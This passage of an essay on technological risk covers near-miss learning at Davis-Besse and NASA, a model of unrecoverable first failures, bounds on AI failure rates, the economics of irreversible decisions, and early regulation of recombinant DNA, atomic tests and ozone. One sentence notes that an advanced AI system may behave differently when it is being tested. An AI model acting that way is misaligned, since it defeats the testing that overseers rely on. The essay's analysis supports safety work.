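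Davis-Besse later produced one of the best-known cases. In February 2002 workers inspected the nozzles that the control rods pass through to enter the reactor vessel, which led to the discovery of a cavity in the vessel's thick steel lid. Water had leaked from a cracked nozzle, probably for six to eight years, and the boric acid in it had eaten through the steel. Over about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water.

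Later that year the plant's owner found two more defects. After a large leak, emergency pumps have to draw the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and send it back through the reactor. Loose paint and insulation could have blocked the sump's screen, and even a little debris would have damaged the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the combined risk from all three defects over the year before the discovery. The table gives its estimates for a leak followed by a blocked sump. The last column is the product of the three probabilities in each row.

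| Size of leak | Probability of the leak in that year | Sump fails | Operators cannot recover | Core damage by this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0048 |
| Medium | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

These paths add up to about 0.005. The NRC's total was higher, at 0.006, or about 1 in 170, because it included other paths, such as the failure of the high-pressure pumps after a medium leak. That total was six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

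The figure is much less certain than it looks. To estimate the chance of a leak, the NRC asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it might have grown, then simulated many possible histories. The sump was a larger source of uncertainty, and under some assumptions about it the risk of core damage came close to one in ten.

The calculation was still useful because it showed how the defects made each other worse. In a plant with a sound lid, the NRC's best estimate put the risk from the blocked sump at only a few in a million, since the plant would hardly ever have needed the sump. The corroded lid made a leak likely, and the blocked sump made a leak much harder to survive. Someone judging each defect separately would have missed most of the danger. But the final figure appeared almost three years after the discovery, by which time the plant had been repaired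 and restarted, so the NRC could use it only for later decisions.

American reactors now have fewer significant accident precursors. The NRC lists more than 30 in the 1970s, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one, Davis-Besse, from 2000 to 2024. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of any kind from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of these, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

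The decline fits the view that the industry learned from its near misses. But Three Mile Island also brought new training, equipment and rules, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each. Davis-Besse had six significant precursors before 2002. Three of them involved trouble with emergency feedwater, a backup supply that helps cool the reactor. This suggests the plant's owners were slow to learn even from repeated warnings.

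### The foam strikes before Columbia

NASA ran the pilots' reporting system well but did much worse with the near misses of its own space shuttle. Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The designers worried that pieces would break off and damage the shuttle's fragile heat shield, so the original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris hit the shuttle so many times that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which pictures existed.

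Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. The board found that this ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. NASA had not noticed two of these cases until the board asked it to look again.

At first NASA recorded each loss of foam it noticed from the ramp as an "in-flight anomaly", which someone had to resolve before the next launch. But engineers could close an anomaly by repairing the shuttle or by explaining why the damage was acceptable, without stopping the foam from coming off. After many safe landings, managers came to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the ramp on Atlantis's tank and hit one of the booster rockets. This time managers did not record an anomaly. They asked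 for an explanation, but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

When managers met to approve the first of those flights, the argument on a briefing slide was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which the ramp was known to have lost foam. NASA's safety office also put the chance that the ramp would stay intact at 99%. To get that figure, it counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, left out three earlier losses from the left one, and assumed that no foam was lost on flights without pictures.

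Even a correct count of safe landings would have proved little. The most relevant flights were the three on which the ramp had lost foam. If each such loss had a one in three chance of destroying the shuttle, all three flights would still have landed safely about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Managers therefore could not tell from the record whether foam was harmless or they had been lucky. To find out, they needed to know what a piece of that size would do to each part of the shuttle it might hit.

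On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of foam insulation broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of its left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators later fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

Two earlier flights had given better warnings. In 1988 debris from a booster rocket knocked a tile off Atlantis and exposed the metal underneath. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said the heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA changed the material on the booster and closed the case. In 1992 something gouged the front edge of Atlantis's right wing, which had the same kind of panels that failed on Columbia. NASA described the cause as "most likely orbital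 debris" but never established the source.

The board found that NASA had a process for analysing hazards when it designed or changed a part, but none for revising the analysis after an anomaly. At the NRC, an analyst must go back to the model when an event passes the screening. With a similar rule, someone at NASA might have asked what foam could do to a wing.

### Do organisations learn from near misses?

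Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people see a lucky escape as a warning. In their first study, students and people working for NASA rated the manager of a fictional space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much more highly than after the failure.

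Dillon and Tinsley asked other participants to decide whether to drive a rover across Mars when a severe dust storm was likely. They all knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, but only one group read that the rover had come through earlier storms. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

The people who drove on had mostly not changed their estimate of the odds. They still put the chance of failure at about 40% but were more comfortable with it. Feeling safer after surviving a danger can be reasonable, since survival is some evidence that the danger is smaller than one thought, but these people had mostly not drawn that conclusion. The experiments tested individuals making imaginary decisions, so they cannot show how a whole organisation behaves, especially one with a formal system for reviewing near misses. They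 do make it easier to understand how experienced NASA managers could watch foam hit the shuttle for twenty years and become less worried.

Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and compared how well the number of past successes and the number of past failures each predicted later results. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. This is discouraging for learning from near misses, because a launch that nearly failed is normally recorded as a success, as the Atlantis flight of October 2002 was.

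But the usual statistical method for such studies can show learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which cites the launch study, applied the method to simulated data in which nobody learned anything and still got strong, statistically significant results. Applying better methods to data on liver transplants, it found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

For example, suppose that many companies launch two rockets each, every launch has a 50% chance of success, and nobody learns. Companies whose first launch failed will succeed half the time on their second, so they will appear to have improved from 0% to 50%, while those whose first launch succeeded will appear to have declined from 100% to 50%. A researcher who compares each company with its own earlier record could mistake this for learning from failure. Rocket makers investigate their failures thoroughly,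 so they may well have learned from them, but the launch study is weaker evidence of this than it first appears.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley later studied whether American airlines learned from near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warning signs. Their method may have some of the same weaknesses. Still, the result agrees with the experiments and the shuttle's history, and together they suggest that organisations rarely learn from near misses unless someone makes the danger plain.

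### What has to be true for the method to work

A near miss can teach people how to prevent a disaster only if both lie on the same causal path, so that a remedy for one also prevents the other. Somebody must also already have a model of that path, or nobody will recognise the event as a near miss. The United crew's near miss in 1974 met both conditions, since a pilot who almost hits a mountain can see what could have happened without a theory.

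If minor incidents have different causes from disasters, an institution can work hard to prevent them and be no safer from a disaster. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a low and falling rate of personal injuries gave managers false confidence about the risk of a major accident. Most personal injuries come from falls, burns and other everyday accidents, and preventing these does little to stop a tower from overflowing with flammable liquid. Likewise, fixing the failures of weaker AI systems may do little to prevent those of stronger ones if the two fail in different ways.

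People can see a precursor to a disaster and dismiss it as a nuisance if nobody understands how one leads to the other. Rust and dried boric acid were visible on the Davis-Besse reactor's lid in 2000, two years before anyone found the cavity. Engineers knew that nozzles could crack, but they worried mainly about cracks running around a nozzle, which could shoot it out of the lid. They did not expect a leak to eat so deeply into the lid, and the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes this kind of damage as unforeseen. Workers found the cavity only because cracks of the kind engineers feared had turned up at another plant in 2001 and the NRC had asked for inspections to look for them.

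Before the cavity was found, nobody could have learned of the danger from the calculation. In the standard model of the plant, the chance of a large leak was 5 in a million per year. Once the NRC knew about the cavity, it put the chance for that year at 3 in 100, which is 6,000 times as high.

The models have improved but still have gaps. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and high winds in 2020. In 2024 most of the models still did not include fires inside the plant, so analysts had to assess that risk separately, using whatever other studies they could find. Yet the event with the highest figure on the NRC's list of significant precursors, a 40% chance of core damage, was a fire. It started at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, when an engineer was using a candle to look for air leaks.

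## Why learning from failure cannot remove the risk of the first failure

Airlines, chemical companies and nuclear regulators could learn from accidents because every accident left most of the world unharmed. In *Existential Risks* (2002), and again in 2013, the philosopher Bostrom argued that people cannot learn this way from existential risks. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. After such an outcome, he argued, nobody would be in a position to use the lessons, so people have to foresee new kinds of threat and accept the sacrifices that prevention requires before they have seen any harm.

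Bostrom also doubted that existing institutions would help much. People learned to manage danger through long experience of wild animals, poisonous food, epidemics and accidents such as Bhopal. These disasters happened many times, and humanity as a whole recovered from all of them. Nobody has seen an existential disaster, so people may not fear one as much as they should. Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* restates the problem in terms taken from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Someone who solves many problems by trial and error also gets better at learning, and so needs fewer errors the next time. Air accident investigators could develop this skill over decades of crashes, but there are no earlier existential disasters to practise on.

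Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which is one of Bostrom's examples, some people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people have to decide based on what they know. If the worry had been correct, the test would have confirmed it by causing the disaster.

Bostrom's point that nobody learns from their own extinction is true almost by definition, but it does not establish how many of a technology's failures would be of that kind. Most technologies also fail in smaller ways that people can study. Burton objects that sorting disasters by whether humanity would survive them encourages people to think of a catastrophe as a single event and neglect the process that leads up to it. People may be able to see and interrupt the earlier stages of that process,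 as they do with the precursors of a reactor accident. An institution therefore needs to know how likely the first serious failure is to be unrecoverable.

### A model of the first failure

A small model makes the argument more exact. Its numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for AI.

Suppose a technology causes serious failures at random, at a steady rate *h* of 10% a year. A share *u* of these failures is unrecoverable, meaning that nobody can investigate, correct the fault and continue. A purely reactive institution does nothing until the first failure and then, if society survives, cuts the failure rate by a share *r*. A purely anticipatory institution cuts the rate by a share *a* at the start and learns nothing afterwards. The model gives the chance of an unrecoverable failure within *T* = 30 years.

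At a steady rate *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years without any serious failure is e^(−hT). With these numbers it is e^(−3), or about 5%, so there is a 95% chance that at least one failure happens. The first failure is unrecoverable with probability *u*. The chance that a first failure happens within the period and is unrecoverable is therefore:

u(1 − e^(−hT))

If half of all failures are unrecoverable, this is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The formula does not contain *r*, because the institution has no failure to learn from until the first one happens. The reactive institution's risk therefore cannot fall below this value, however well it learns.

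The total risk is somewhat higher than the floor if the institution learns imperfectly. With *r* at 90%, serious failures continue at 1% a year after the first, and half of them are unrecoverable. Averaged over all the dates on which the first failure might happen, the added risk is:

(1 − u) × [1 − e^(−hT) − (e^(−kT) − e^(−hT)) × h/(h − k)], where k = u(1 − r)h

This comes to about 5%, which brings the total to 52%. The anticipatory institution's risk is simpler to calculate, because its rate of unrecoverable failures is u(1 − a)h from the beginning. Its risk over the whole period is:

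1 − e^(−u(1 − a)hT)

The table gives the results for two values of *u*.

| What the institution does | Risk over 30 years if half of failures are unrecoverable | Risk if 2% are unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 5.8% |
| Cuts the rate by 90% after the first failure | 52% | 2.3% |
| Learns perfectly after the first failure | 47.5% | 1.9% |
| Cuts the rate by 50% beforehand | 53% | 3.0% |
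| Cuts the rate by 90% beforehand | 14% | 0.6% |
| Cuts it by 50% beforehand and by a further 90% after the first failure | 41% | 1.7% |

When half of all failures are unrecoverable, an institution that is already excellent at learning from failure could lower its risk only from 52% to 47.5% by learning perfectly. Acting early is not enough either if the precautions are too weak. An institution that halves its failure rate beforehand still faces a risk of 53%. It would need to cut the rate by about 51% to match the excellent learner and by 57% to match the perfect one, and only a much larger cut, such as 90%, would greatly reduce the risk. With no failures to count, the institution may find it hard to tell whether its precautions have cut the failure rate by 50% or by 90%.

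When only 2% of failures are unrecoverable, learning from them is a reasonable strategy. The excellent learner's risk is 2.3%, lower than that of an institution that halves the failure rate beforehand, and society will probably have a recoverable failure to learn from. But even a recoverable failure can kill thousands of people.

An institution can also lower the floor by making failures easier to survive, as Morone and Woodhouse recommend. If containment reduced the unrecoverable share from 50% to 5%, the floor would fall from 47.5% to under 5%, and learning would again remove most of the risk. Learning from near misses can raise *a* instead, by reducing the rate of serious failures before the first one happens.

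The model leaves out several things that could change the comparison. Early failures might be milder than later ones, perhaps because the technology is still weak. A reactive institution would then do better than the table shows, if its lessons from the mild failures also applied to severe ones. The comparison also depends on the length of the period. A single 90% cut leaves some danger in every later year, so over 300 years the risk would reach 78%, compared with 50% for the perfect learner. An institution that acts early therefore has to keep reducing the danger.

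### What people can infer from a clean record

People often take a long period without disaster as evidence that a technology is safe. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on the number of trials. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians consider such a run surprising if its chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 shows that the run becomes surprising once *p* exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

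Suppose that companies have released 20 AI models without a serious failure. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 3/20, or 15% per release (the exact figure is 14%). If a type of airplane has made 30 million flights without a fatal crash, the bound is 1 in 10 million per flight, which is more than a million times lower. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 releases would fail seriously, companies would need about 3,000 releases without a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 20 releases are too few to rule out a rate that most people would find alarming.

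Releases may be the wrong thing to count for failures that could happen in any conversation, such as dangerously bad medical advice. People have used AI models in billions of conversations, so the number of trials for these failures might be closer to aviation's than to twenty. But those conversations would reveal little about a fault in the model itself that causes harm only under conditions that have not yet arisen, just as thousands of uneventful days at Davis-Besse did not reveal whether its emergency sump would work.

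The formula also assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. This is roughly true of two flights on the same type of airplane. But a new AI model can usually do things that earlier models could not, which is why companies release it. The 15% bound therefore applies, at best, to more models of the kind that companies have already released.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

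Disasters that would kill everyone pose a further problem, because nobody can find one in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the world look safer in the historical record than it is. They focus mainly on natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces of past events.

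For example, imagine a hundred planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of being hit by a huge asteroid during some long period. Intelligent life survives on every planet the asteroids miss but on only one in ten of those they hit. Fifty planets escape and keep their inhabitants, as do five of the fifty that are hit. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets have a crater, so their scientists might estimate the risk at 9% when it was 50%. If no one survived an impact, no inhabited planet would have a crater, however common impacts were.

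The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denying that the missing histories create a survivorship bias in estimates of risk. One reason to agree is that being alive is evidence about the risk. Suppose a fatal impact had a 50% chance of happening during the period on one theory and a 5% chance on another. People had a 50% chance of surviving on the first theory and a 95% chance on the second, so finding themselves alive should shift the odds towards the second by a factor of almost two. The opposing view is that survival should not shift the odds at all, since anyone able to consider the question must have survived.

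Thomas's position seems stronger. A man who pulls the trigger of a revolver five times and lives has good reason to think that it may not be loaded, even though he would not have been alive to notice the other outcome. But the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials, and twenty AI releases are too few for the dispute to make much difference to what anyone should conclude from them. Even if a clean record shows that a fatal failure is unlikely, it gives investigators nothing like the wreck of TWA 800 to study, so nobody can use it to learn how the failure would happen or how to prevent it.

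### When it pays to wait

If people cannot learn from the first failure, they might still learn by delaying the decision that could cause it. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1970s, starting with environmental decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop wilderness that nobody can later restore.

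Suppose a dam would earn $1 million in its first few years. After that, there is a 60% chance that it earns another $10 million and a 40% chance that it causes a net loss of $10 million, because the valley it flooded proves to have been very valuable. Building now has an expected value of $3 million (1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), so it looks worthwhile. But if people will learn the valley's value within those first few years, they can wait and build only if the dam would earn the $10 million. They give up the first $1 million, and the expected value rises to $6 million (0.6 × 10).

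Waiting has an advantage only if undoing the dam would be costly or impossible and people would learn something by waiting. If they could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, they should build at once, collect the first $1 million and undo the work if the news were bad, for an expected $7 million. If they would learn nothing by waiting, the delay would only cost them the first $1 million. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open until more information arrives quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay has no benefit if it cannot resolve people's ignorance.

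Arrow and Fisher's result held for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build the dam, and for cases in which benefits rise in proportion to the amount built. Later economists found cases in which it seemed to fail when people could choose how much to build and benefits were not proportional to that amount. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reviewed these cases in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) and concluded that the result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

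Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The longer it doesn't happen, the more confident people become that it never will.

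In their numerical example, the estimated chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. When disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it, and each of these suffers damage worth one to five times its output. On these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

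If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best policy takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster progress also means worse disasters. They also discount the future at 4% a year. When the technology improves almost that fast, later years count nearly as much as the present, so a short delay loses little while a permanent loss becomes very large. For the most exposed sector, the expected loss from adopting in the first year is about 1.7 times a year's output in the slower case and about 10 times in the faster one. The figure of 60 years therefore depends heavily on the small gap between 3.8% and 4%. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

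Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people discover harms only through use. His model has two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

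Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but may also do damage of 3, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. If they could learn nothing from using AI, they should adopt it only when the chance of damage is below 33%. If they can learn by using it and can also stop, then in Gans's model full adoption is best at any chance of damage up to about 49%. Above 33%, they accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. If they cannot stop using it, full adoption is best only when the chance of damage is below about 21%, and at 30% they should begin with about 59% of full use.

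Whether to speed up or slow down thus depends partly on how people find out about harm, and for AI each assumption is probably true of some dangers. Companies can test a model for dangerous chemical knowledge before releasing it, but they may not discover how it affects schools or elections until millions of people use it. Neither model covers an unrecoverable failure. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a government can still move half the affected sectors back to the old technology after a disaster, and they note that their way of counting damage may not suit existential risk. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, and his case for early adoption relies on a second period in which people use what they learned in the first. If the damage could prevent that second period, early adoption would be much harder to justify.

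In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that can expand a technology but cannot reverse the expansion, while people learn about its dangers both from its use and from the passage of time. The company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly, so it is too willing to take risks. They recommend that a regulator limit how far the company may expand in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator does not need to know what the company knows. If a company with such a strong reason to expand stays below the limit, it has probably learned of a danger, and its caution also benefits society.

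They also point out that waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns more about the danger, because it gives researchers time to develop protections and governments time to pass laws. In the earlier model, these protections and laws lower the rate of failure, or the share of failures that are unrecoverable, before the first failure happens.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, but they think the 2023 public letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is good, because much of what researchers know about these systems came from building and studying them. The first relies on only three years without significant harm. Even at the model's rate of one serious failure every ten years on average, there would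 be about a 74% chance of no serious failure in three years.

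## How institutions act before any harm has occurred

An institution that cannot safely wait for a first failure has to act while it still knows little about the danger. Morone and Woodhouse found five strategies that American regulators had used in this situation, and combined them into a general system. Regulators first protect against the possible hazard, and they err on the side of caution in how much protection they require. They then reduce their uncertainty through tests and experience, and give the most important risks attention first. As they learn more, they tighten or relax the original precautions.

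### The five strategies

Regulators can protect people at several points between an error and a catastrophe.

| What regulators do | Example |
|---|---|
| Ban a technology or its riskiest uses | The American ban on most fluorocarbon sprays |
| Limit how much of it people use | A ceiling on fluorocarbon production, which the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 but never imposed |
| Stop errors from causing an accident | Emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors |
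| Contain the accident | Sealed laboratories for genetic research |
| Reduce the harm it does | Iodide pills, which help prevent thyroid cancer after a reactor accident |

Morone and Woodhouse regard containment as the ideal, because it rules out a catastrophe while letting people keep the technology. But it is rarely possible, since farmers and factories spread toxic chemicals too widely for anyone to contain them, and nobody can enclose part of the atmosphere. A complete ban would work for almost any hazard but would give up all the technology's benefits, so regulators usually combine several weaker measures.

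Regulators have to decide how strict these measures should be before anyone has the facts that decision depends on. Early nuclear regulators asked whether a containment building would withstand the worst accident they found credible, instead of the most likely one. Regulators can also require a company to prove that its product is safe before selling it, instead of having to prove it dangerous themselves. American food law took this to an extreme in the Delaney Clause of 1958, which prohibits any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, no matter how weak the effect or small the dose. Officials rarely applied it. By the 1980s chemists could find traces of questionable substances in virtually all food, and Morone and Woodhouse thought the clause was probably no longer realistic.

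Tests can supply some of the experience that regulators lack. In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor hard to control. They let the water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the reactors stayed stable, and then designed power plants that work this way. But testing takes time and money. By the 1980s toxicologists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of the more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use to see whether they caused cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency chose which chemicals to examine first by considering how much of a chemical companies produced, how closely its structure resembled that of known carcinogens, and how people came into contact with it.

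Learning from experience is also part of the system, so even anticipatory institutions need some reactive competence. Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators were worse at learning from experience than at any of the other strategies. Regulators tended to wait for errors to appear, rather than deciding in advance what to watch for and ensuring that any error would get immediate attention.

The evidence for the system as a whole is limited. Morone and Woodhouse studied five technological risks, none of which had yet led to a catastrophe in the United States, so they had no failures to compare with the successes. They accept that part of the good record may be due to luck or to harm that had not yet appeared. None of the five cases followed the system completely, but research on recombinant DNA came close.

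### Recombinant DNA, from pause to relaxation

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in some animals, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan that summer while taking a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. Other scientists were alarmed that the new bacteria could cause tumours in people and might start an epidemic of an unknown disease if a laboratory worker swallowed some. Berg cancelled the experiment. The following June, Mertz discovered that an enzyme leaves "sticky ends" when it cuts DNA, which let her join pieces from two different organisms.

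Concern grew as the technique developed. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*, asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous until they understood the risks better. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write safety guidelines. Scientists observed the pause, although no law required it.

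In February 1975, scientists working on recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in California. After four days they agreed to continue their pause on especially risky experiments and allow the rest under safety rules. They had concerns besides disease, and in her case study of the conference Katja Grace also considers the risks of legal liability and of future control by legislators.

The NIH turned the scientists' rules into formal guidelines in June 1976. It prohibited experiments that used more than ten litres of bacterial culture or deliberately released altered organisms outdoors. It also prohibited work with DNA from certain dangerous microbes, work with genes for certain toxins, the creation of some plant diseases, and the transfer of drug resistance to organisms that cause disease. Researchers could ask for an exception if they showed that they had taken enough precautions.

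For everything else, the NIH graded experiments by their possible danger and required stricter containment for the higher grades. Part of the containment was physical. The least dangerous work needed little more than ordinary good practice, while the most dangerous needed a specially built laboratory with air locks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air.

The other part was biological, and relied on bacteria that would die if they escaped. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. Riskier experiments required even weaker bacteria, so biologists created a strain that could not make several substances it needed to live and survived only where somebody supplied them. An accident would have to defeat both kinds of containment to do serious harm. If each failed once in a thousand accidents, and the failures were unrelated,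 both would fail once in a million.

With these protections in place, scientists studied whether the bacteria could escape and survive, whether they could pass the new DNA to other organisms, and whether that DNA could make them dangerous. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within days. Over two years, other researchers never found K-12 in the stools of 64 people who worked with it using only standard precautions. But experts who reviewed the evidence at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 warned that antibiotics, starvation or an unusual diet could help bacteria settle in the gut.

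The NIH paid for an experiment that tried to create a dangerous organism. Researchers put the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* in various ways and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations made any mice ill, and it did so much less often than the virus alone would have. When researchers gave similar bacteria to hamsters, no tumours developed under normal conditions, but some did when the bacteria carried two copies of the viral DNA, an arrangement that might arise by accident.

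Most biologists found these results reassuring. A few critics replied, correctly, that the sick mice had caught the virus by a route that did not exist before gene splicing. But laboratories already handled the virus itself, which was more dangerous than the altered bacteria, so the experiments gave little reason to restrict the new work more tightly than existing work with the virus.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages. In 1978 it reduced biological containment for work with K-12 to the lowest level, and in 1981 it exempted most such work. By the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment. Members of Congress had proposed sixteen bills on the subject in 1977, but Congress lost interest and passed none of them.

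Some critics thought biologists had played down the danger once outside regulation threatened their work. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, since it both funded and regulated the research. Morone and Woodhouse answer that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, yet experts never stopped arguing about reactors. That reply is fair but incomplete, because reactor rules mostly restricted an industry, while the NIH's rules restricted the scientists who were judging the risk. The better answer is that critics could examine the experiments for themselves, and few found much to fear.

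Morone and Woodhouse think this case came closest to a complete system because the NIH took precautions early, tested the worst fears first, and changed its rules as the results came in. They also think it was the easiest of their cases, since researchers could both contain the hazard and test it. They could do neither with confidence for a large reactor. The bacteria also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them, which people cannot assume of an advanced AI system.

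Nobody had fallen ill when the scientists paused in 1974, so this was as purely anticipatory as real cases get. They still had some evidence, since they knew that certain viruses cause tumours and that laboratory workers sometimes catch what they study. Because the danger turned out to be small, the case is more useful for learning how to find out whether a fear is justified than how to stop a catastrophe. The reassuring results also applied only to what scientists had tested. Releasing altered organisms outdoors raised separate questions, and in 1984 a federal judge delayed a field trial of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost because the NIH had approved it without an adequate environmental review.

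### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the atomic bomb worried about a risk that they could not test on a small scale. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible, and the project went ahead.

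Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the full argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first test. A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. The physicists therefore compared the energy that fusion would supply with the energy that extremely hot air loses as its electrons give off radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate near the highest they thought possible. Even at that rate, the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature, and the reaction would die out. They also found that heating enough air would take a far larger bomb than any then under consideration. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

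Of the five strategies, the physicists could use little except caution, which they applied by making pessimistic assumptions. No building could contain a burning atmosphere, and they could not learn from a first error. They had no harm to study and no direct evidence of the danger, so they had to rely on nuclear theory and measurements of other reactions.

They were right, but the same laboratory later made a wrong prediction by relying on theory alone. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its Los Alamos designers expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million, mainly because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers had used their best estimate of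 the lithium's effect. The ignition calculation was safer because it allowed for errors in its estimates, although pessimistic numbers don't protect against a process nobody has thought of.

### The ozone layer

Scientists' concern about the ozone layer also began with theory, but they could check it piece by piece. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland raised the alarm in 1974. They proposed that chlorofluorocarbons drift into the stratosphere over a period of years, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

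Scientists could not confirm this by measuring ozone, because its level varies by as much as 25% from day to day, and most thought they would not recognise a loss until it reached about 5%. They tested the separate steps instead. Using balloons, they found fluorocarbons in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts, and less and less of them above about nine miles, which suggested that something was breaking them down. In the laboratory, ultraviolet lamps released chlorine from fluorocarbon molecules. On other flights, they found more hydrochloric acid high in the stratosphere than lower down, as expected if chlorine were forming there.

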